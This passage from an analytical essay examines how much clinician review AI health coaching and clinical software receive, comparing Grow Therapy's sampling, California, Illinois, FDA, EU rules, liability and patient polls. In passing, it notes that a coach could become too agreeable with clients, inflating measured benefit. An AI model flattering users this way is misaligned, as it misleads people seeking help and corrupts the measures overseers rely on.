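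The rate of missed crises is also unknown. Smalley claims that the system correctly identifies 99% of potential safety concerns but does not explain how the company established this. To measure it, clinicians would have to read conversations that the software had not paused. If they read 3,000 chosen at random and found no missed crisis, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, or about 350 missed crises over the ten months.

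The evidence of benefit comes mainly from the judge, which rated clients' language as becoming more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, and clients as expressing more motivation or readiness to act by the end of 64.9%. There was no comparison group. A client may also sound happier because the coach has agreed with them, so these measures could improve if the coach became too agreeable, which is the fault clinicians were trying to remove. Ramotar, Scult and colleagues (2026) sensibly call such results "early signals, not clinical proof" in *Responsible AI in mental health*, a company white paper written when nearly 80,000 clients had used the coach.

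The account's five authors all have ties to Grow. Three work for the company, one advises it, and one collaborates with it on research. They may be right about the faults they found, but outsiders would need the transcripts or the reviewers' ratings to check whether they missed any others.

A stronger study could randomly assign some clients' conversations to full review by their therapists and others to Grow's current method. Independent clinicians would look for harmful advice in both groups. Grow could also add invented conversations with known faults to the ones clinicians review, to measure how many faults they catch. This might also keep them alert. Airport security routinely does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to the bag scans that screeners inspect.

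### The case for closer clinician oversight

The main objection to Grow's approach is that sampling does little to protect individual clients. A client's own therapist could correct bad advice at the next session, but only if the therapist reads the conversation or the client mentions it.

Scult and colleagues acknowledge that the American Psychological Association's ethical guidance for psychologists, published in June 2025, emphasises substantive clinician oversight. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* lists human oversight and professional accountability among its recommendations. A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy similarly holds that human accountability remains essential and that AI output needs critical evaluation.

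None of this necessarily requires reading every message. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025) supports part of Grow's case. It calls ongoing human audits of a representative sample "the only scalable way to monitor systemic risks". It also accepts that AI tools may support an ongoing relationship with a therapist, provided they do not replace it. Grow presents its coach this way.

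However, the association's advisory calls for more than Grow has shown. A representative sample has to reflect ordinary conversations, but Grow deliberately reads more of the suspicious ones. Its random sample could be representative if large enough. The association also wants independent audits of safety, effectiveness, bias and data security before release. Grow hired an outside firm to test the coach's security and its handling of sensitive subjects, but Scult and colleagues describe no independent test of whether it helps clients.

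The advisory also recommends that clinicians regularly go over an app's guidance with their patients. Grow makes this easier than most chatbot companies do because therapists can open the conversations during a session. Scult and colleagues do not report how many therapists read the conversations.

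## Laws and liability: who must review the advice and who answers for it

Grow Therapy chose how many coaching conversations its clinicians would read. Laws limit companies' choice about this, mainly where software deals with diagnosis, treatment or therapy. None of the rules compared below requires a clinician to check ordinary lifestyle advice, such as a suggestion to walk after lunch.

An exercise plan for a person with heart disease is a harder case. Suppose a 64-year-old woman had a heart attack two years ago and takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Her AI coach tells her to replace three gentle walks a week with fast uphill intervals that bring her heart rate to 130 beats a minute. This could be ordinary coaching for a healthy person her age, but on a beta blocker she might have to push herself dangerously hard to reach 130. A cardiologist would want to know her medicines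 and the result of her last exercise test before approving the plan.

### California's disclaimer, and how review removes it

California gives clinics an incentive to review AI messages but does not require them to. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The disclaimer must appear at the top of an email, stay on the screen throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

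A clinic can leave out both the disclaimer and the instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law does not define those words, set a minimum time for the review, require a record of it, or require the reviewer to know the subject. A physician who opened the woman's exercise plan for five seconds and sent it might still claim the exemption, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was a review.

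The provider's licence or certificate must fall under the state's own rules for health professions. So a coach whose only credential is from the NBHWC, a private board, could not remove the disclaimer by approving the plan.

The law also doesn't specify when the review must happen. A message that reaches the patient before anyone has reviewed it, as Mo's messages could, would presumably need the disclaimer. So would most messages in a service that checks only a sample.

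The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each draft, but it removes the warning even if the reviewer misses an error, as physicians often did in Biro's simulation. A June 2024 version of the bill included a label for messages that AI had generated and a human had reviewed, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024). The final law has no such label, so a patient may be unable to tell an approved draft from a message the doctor wrote. The label might have made patients read more carefully, but it might also have made them distrust good advice that their doctor had checked properly.

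Much lifestyle coaching falls outside this law. The woman's cardiology clinic has to follow the law if it sends the exercise plan, but a fitness company that is not a clinic can send the same plan without a disclaimer. Sweetch and CoachAI would probably be exempt for another reason, because they used no generative AI.

Regulators enforce the law through facility and clinic licences and through the medical boards that discipline physicians. The law does not provide for compensating patients.

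Since January 2026, another California law, AB 489, has barred AI from using titles or phrases that imply it is a licensed professional, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains in *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*. CoachAI's invitation to think of the chatbot as "your virtual physician" would be risky in California today.

### A newer California law on professional judgement

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1979, which covers clinical decisions as well as messages. GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking service, reproduces the text in *AB 1979* (2026). Like most California laws signed in the autumn, the law should take effect in January.

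Under AB 1979, a clinic may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to instruct unlicensed staff in such a function. A clinic therefore couldn't have a lay coach pass on the software's instructions about the woman's beta blocker. Reminders and other messages that involve no professional judgement are exempt.

When AI informs a patient's care, the clinic must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement. This is weaker than a duty to review. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) shows how the bill changed:

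1. One version required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional exercised judgement when reviewing and approving the decision.
2. A later version required only that the professional retain the ability to exercise judgement when reviewing and approving it.
3. The final version dropped both the rule against relying solely on the output and the reference to reviewing and approving.

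So a clinic could comply with this part of the law even if its clinicians seldom used their ability to intervene. The ban on independent clinical work does more to keep a clinician involved, but its effect depends on which functions need a licence. Prescribing a beta blocker requires one, while designing an exercise programme often doesn't, since personal trainers do it without a licence. A plan for someone recovering from a heart attack falls between these cases, and AB 1979 does not make clear whether it requires a licence.

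The nurses' union that sponsored the bill wanted stronger protection for clinical judgement than it got. The Medical Board of California stayed neutral on the July version, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

AB 1979 affects coaching apps more directly through its privacy rules. It extends California's medical privacy law to companies that offer consumers a "health care chatbot" for managing their health information or a medical condition. A chatbot that uses information about "wellness" counts if the company markets it as supporting health services. A coaching company could therefore have to protect the woman's conversations like medical records without having to let a clinician review the advice in them.

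### Illinois: approval by a licensed therapist

Illinois has a much stricter law, but only for therapy. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, such as keeping records. AI may suggest a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even if a therapist reads them afterwards. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

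Unlike California, Illinois doesn't accept a disclaimer in place of approval. Its ban on therapeutic conversations also rules out the arrangement that Alan tested with Mo, at least for therapy, because a chatbot would be talking to the client even if a professional checked it within 15 minutes. These rules probably explain why Grow Therapy doesn't offer its coach in Illinois.

The law does not cover advice on food and exercise, or self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It would cover the woman's exercise plan only if a therapist used the plan to treat her, for instance for depression after the heart attack. Stress coaching is closer to the boundary. A lesson on breathing exercises is probably self-help, but a chatbot that discusses why the woman panics whenever her heart beats fast may be providing therapy, even if the company calls it something else.

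Utah also restricts AI chatbots in mental health care, and Scult and colleagues expect stricter rules in New York.

### The FDA: can the professional check the reasoning?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. In January 2026 it revised two guidance documents that explain the exceptions. Guidance does not bind companies or courts, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law.

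Under its guidance on general wellness products, which covers ordinary coaching, the FDA does not intend to regulate low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. These products can mention a disease if experts widely accept that healthy habits help people prevent it or live well with it. An app that reminds the woman to take a gentle walk would probably qualify, and no clinician would have to review its advice. An app that claims to treat her heart disease by setting a target heart rate probably would not qualify, because that claim goes beyond encouraging a healthy lifestyle and the app could injure her.

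The other document concerns clinical decision support, software that helps professionals make decisions about patients. To escape regulation as a device, such software must meet four conditions set by federal law:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health care professional.
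- The professional can independently review the basis for them, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely mainly on the software.

Under the 2026 version, the FDA no longer intends to regulate software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is medically appropriate and the other conditions hold. An exercise plan would seldom qualify, since a cardiologist could usually choose among several safe ones.

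The FDA requires the software to make review possible, but it does not check whether a particular cardiologist read the explanation. Chanda's study suggests that reading it may not be enough, because physicians often gave up a correct answer when they found the LLM's sources convincing.

If the software recommends the interval plan to a cardiologist and shows which guideline and test results it used, the FDA might not regulate the software. If it sends the same plan directly to the woman as treatment, the exception for decision support does not apply, because she is not a health care professional. This gives companies a legal reason to put a clinician between the software and the patient, even if the clinician has little time to review the plan.

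### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its detailed rules on human oversight only to "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. Software that guides treatment usually needs this assessment. An ordinary AI fitness coach usually isn't a medical device, so these rules don't apply to it, though the Act separately requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI.

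Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

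Article 14 does not require a person to approve every message. It requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally verify a match. A hospital could therefore have a cardiologist supervise many exercise plans at once, provided the risk was low enough and the cardiologist could intervene effectively. Developers have to match the oversight to the risk, so a plan for a heart patient should get closer attention than a reminder to stretch.

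These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028.

### One exercise plan under five rules

The woman could get her interval plan from AI software at her cardiology clinic or from a fitness app unconnected to any clinic. The table shows how the rules apply to each. In practice, the result would depend on what each product did and how the company advertised it.

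| Rule | Clinic's software sends the plan | Fitness app sends the plan | What the rule asks of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Disclaimer, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the message | Not covered | To have read and reviewed the message |
| California, AB 1979 | Software may not act alone if the plan requires a licence | Privacy rules may apply, but not the rules on judgement | To remain able to use independent judgement |
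| Illinois, 2025 law | Not covered unless it is part of therapy | Not covered unless it is part of therapy | To review and approve AI treatment plans |
| FDA guidance, 2026 | Probably a device if it treats her directly; may be exempt if it advises her cardiologist | Probably exempt for general fitness; probably a device if it claims to treat heart disease | To be able to check the basis for a recommendation |
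| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Probably high-risk if it guides treatment | Probably not high-risk if it offers only general fitness advice | To understand, override and stop the system |

The plan is equally dangerous in both columns, but the clinic faces more rules. The fitness app may not know about her heart attack. AMIE's researchers counted any lifestyle recommendation tailored to a patient as medical advice, which would cover both versions. The legal rules instead depend mostly on who sends the advice and what the sender claims it is for.

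A company can therefore avoid some of the rules by calling its product a wellness product. That is reasonable for a step counter, but much less so for an app that asks about heart disease at sign-up and then sets a target heart rate.

### Who may have to pay

A law can require review without specifying who is liable when the review fails. If the woman follows the plan and has another heart attack, to get compensation she would usually have to show that somebody was negligent or that the product was defective, and that this caused her injury. She could have a claim against more than one party.

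The cardiologist who approved the plan may be liable if a competent cardiologist would have stopped it. Blaming the software would be a weak defence, since checking the beta blocker was part of the cardiologist's job. The clinic is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, and it could also be at fault itself, for example for choosing unsuitable software or giving the cardiologist too many plans to check. The software maker may be liable if the program did not account for the beta blocker in her record or the maker failed to warn the clinic about a known weakness.

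In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to a summary of existing law by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).

A software maker could still try to blame the reviewer by arguing that the cardiologist's failure to stop the plan was a *superseding cause*. In law, this is a later event that breaks the connection between an earlier mistake and the injury, so that whoever made the earlier mistake no longer has to pay.

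California's legislature tried to remove this argument in AB 2575, which it passed in August 2026 (final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575*, 2026). A company that had developed, modified, selected or deployed clinical decision support could no longer have argued that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. The company could still have argued that the worker shared the blame, or shown that it had taken reasonable precautions. The rule would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians.

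The difference could be worth a lot of money. Suppose a jury values the woman's injury at $200,000 and each party pays only for its own share of the fault.

| | Share of the fault | Pays if the fault is shared | Pays if the cardiologist's error is a superseding cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maker | 50% | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Clinic | 30% | $60,000 | Up to $200,000 between the clinic and the cardiologist |
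| Cardiologist | 20% | $40,000 | (included above) |

The governor vetoed the bill on 30 September, the day he signed AB 1979. Because of the veto, a software maker can still argue that the reviewer is solely responsible, but a court could reject that argument, especially if the maker knew that busy reviewers often miss this kind of error.

European patients may find it easier to sue the software maker. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. Under the directive, the maker can have to pay for injuries caused by a defect even if the patient doesn't prove negligence, but the patient would still have to show that the software was defective.

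A clinic and a software company can also agree in advance, by contract, which of them will cover a claim. But the two sides can later differ sharply over what they agreed to, as NEDA and Cass did over Tessa's generative upgrade.

### Does the reviewer only absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

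One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation they did not understand. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish pays more attention to how automation had left them with less practice and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

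A clinician who approves AI coaching messages could be in a similar position. Suppose that a clinic gives a doctor 300 drafts to approve in six hours. That allows

6 × 3,600 / 300 = 72 seconds

for each one. If a patient's message and the draft come to 250 words, reading them at 240 words a minute takes about 63 seconds. The doctor has 9 seconds left to open the record, find the woman's beta blocker and reconsider the target heart rate. The clinic can truthfully claim that a doctor reviewed every message, and the doctor's name is on the one that injured her.

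The nurses' union National Nurses United made much the same objection in supporting California's AB 2575, arguing that companies should not be able to "scapegoat" a health worker who used their AI tool. The bill would also have stopped employers from punishing workers solely for overriding the software or relying on it.

The California Hospital Association opposed the bill in a letter with physicians' groups, health plans and others, arguing that workers could override the software without supervision and so harm patients. This is a fair concern, because overrides can be wrong, and some of the physicians' edits in the AMIE trial made good drafts worse. But the bill that reached the governor kept workers' duties to meet the professional standard of care and to follow their employer's written policies, except any that required them to accept the software's output.

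The same letter assured legislators that health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility" for care. The hospitals see this as a safeguard, but it also worries Elish. It is fair to hold clinicians fully responsible only if they have enough time, information and authority to do the job.

The best reply to Elish is that a named, licensed reviewer gives the patient someone to question and hold responsible. The woman can ask her cardiologist why the target was 130. She can complain to the medical board, which can discipline him or her. If she sues, the cardiologist probably has malpractice insurance. An app may offer her only a help page and terms of service that leave the risk with her. Personal responsibility can also make reviewers more careful, as it seems to have done for the physicians in Zhang's study, who felt obliged to verify everything.

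That reply is persuasive about compensation but less so about safety. Malpractice insurance helps the woman after the heart attack, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give a doctor with 72 seconds enough time to prevent one. The two positions are also compatible, because a law can hold a named clinician responsible for careless review and still make the clinic pay for an impossible workload and the software maker pay for a bad design. AB 2575 would have moved California in this direction by leaving room to divide the blame.

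The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 physicians, lists clear rules on liability for errors among the factors affecting whether they adopt AI. More than 80% of them already use AI at work.

### Utah: review as a test that the software can pass

Most of these rules require human oversight as a permanent safeguard. In January 2026, however, Utah began a pilot that temporarily relaxed its rules so that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew certain prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case.

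The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions, and only for patients who already have a prescription. It excludes injections and controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. The patient pays $4 and answers the software's questions. The software is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they go to a pharmacy. After that, the software can renew medicines in that class without prior approval. The software could therefore be renewing blood pressure drugs without prior approval while doctors still review renewals in a rarer class.

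This is a sensible way to spend doctors' time if 250 cases are enough, but they are enough only for fairly common errors. If 1 renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance that at least one appears among the first 250 is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

More than three-quarters of the time, the doctors would see no dangerous renewals. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 250 cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 1.2%, and that assumes the doctors notice every error. The software may also change after the review ends, as Tessa did, so an update should be a reason to repeat the review.

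Doctronic has reported that its AI chose the same treatment as physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is encouraging, but renewing a prescription is a different task. To do it safely, the software has to find out what has changed for the patient since the doctor wrote the prescription, such as a pregnancy or a new medicine.

The company also said it had bought malpractice insurance for the AI. This addresses one reason for having a named clinician, since an injured patient could claim compensation without one. Insurance cannot replace the medical board's power to discipline a doctor, though Utah can end the pilot.

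A state could handle coaching in the same way. Clinicians might approve each of the first few hundred exercise plans for healthy adults and then check only a sample, but continue to approve every plan for people with heart disease. This would work better if regulators first set a limit on errors and planted some in the plans to test the reviewers.

### How Counsel Health and Hims assign the work

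Companies often advertise a doctor's involvement without making clear how much the doctor does. Counsel Health, an American company, combines an AI chat with physicians. Pennic (2026), in *Counsel Health Launches Counsel Studio*, reports that the physicians "supervise every interaction" and step in to message patients directly when necessary. Other companies can build the service into their own apps, and users of Oura, a ring that tracks sleep and heart rate, can already go from their data to a consultation.

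"Supervise every interaction" could mean that a physician reads every message. It could also mean that a physician is available while the AI talks and reads only the conversations that need attention. The first would take a lot of staff. Counsel's systems serve more than 8 million people, according to Pennic. If 1% of them started a conversation on a given day and a physician spent one minute on each, the reading would take

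80,000 / 60 ≈ 1,333 hours,

or about 167 physicians working eight-hour shifts. The true number of conversations may be far smaller.

Counsel also advertises that it resolves 96% of issues "without escalation". If escalation means referral to another doctor or a hospital, the figure may mean that Counsel's own physicians handle most problems. If it means handing the patient from the AI to a physician, physicians take an active part in only 4% of cases.

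Oura announced in November 2026 that it planned to buy Counsel. *AI is coming for primary care* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that a wearables executive at an industry conference that month spoke of the potential for "completely autonomous self-driving doctors". If the sale goes through, one company could supply the heart rate data, the AI that interprets them and the doctor who supervises the AI. That could be safer for the woman with heart disease than an app that knows nothing about her, but it would leave no independent clinic to question the software.

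Hims, which sells treatments online, divides the work between software and clinicians by how serious a problem seems. *Hims Launches AI-Native Weight Loss Care Platform* (Pennic, 2026) describes software that stores weight-loss customers' medicines, doses, weight and past conversations. If a customer reports nausea, the software checks whether the dose went up recently. It gives "non-clinical guidance" if the problem is mild and otherwise passes the case and the relevant history to a clinician.

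The label "non-clinical" covers the advice, but a person or a program must first decide that the nausea is mild. Nausea three days after a higher dose of a weight-loss drug is usually a harmless side effect, but severe stomach pain with vomiting can be a sign of an inflamed pancreas. In California, AB 1979 could create a legal problem for a clinic that uses software to make this decision, if the decision counts as a function that requires a licence.

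Pennic's reports explain who supervises the AI at the two companies, but not who pays if its advice injures somebody. That could depend on contracts between the company, its doctors and its partners, and on the terms each user accepts. Those terms can differ a lot from the advertising, as Alan's do for Mo. Before using Counsel through the Oura app, the woman would need to know which company employs the doctor, which one wrote the software, and whether either accepts responsibility for advice that no doctor read.

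### How much oversight do patients want?

In a Gallup poll from November 2026, over half of American adults said they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*).

*Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 percentage points below the share of patients who said they were. It also reports that 89% of health care providers had used AI in the past year but only 20% had formal training in it. Patients may therefore be relying on clinicians who have not been trained to oversee AI.

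A Pew Research Center survey published two weeks earlier seems less favourable. It found that 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). The wording probably explains much of the difference. Gallup specified that a clinician could overrule the AI, while Pew's phrase "relied on" may suggest a provider who no longer exercises judgement. Pew also found that 47% of Americans expected AI to make relationships between patients and doctors worse, while 10% expected it to make them better (Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026).

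Neither result shows how much review people expect before they trust the advice. A clinician who *can* override the AI may never have read the advice. Alan's current arrangement fits Gallup's description, although most of Mo's replies reach members without human review. A more useful poll would describe that arrangement and ask whether people were still comfortable with it.
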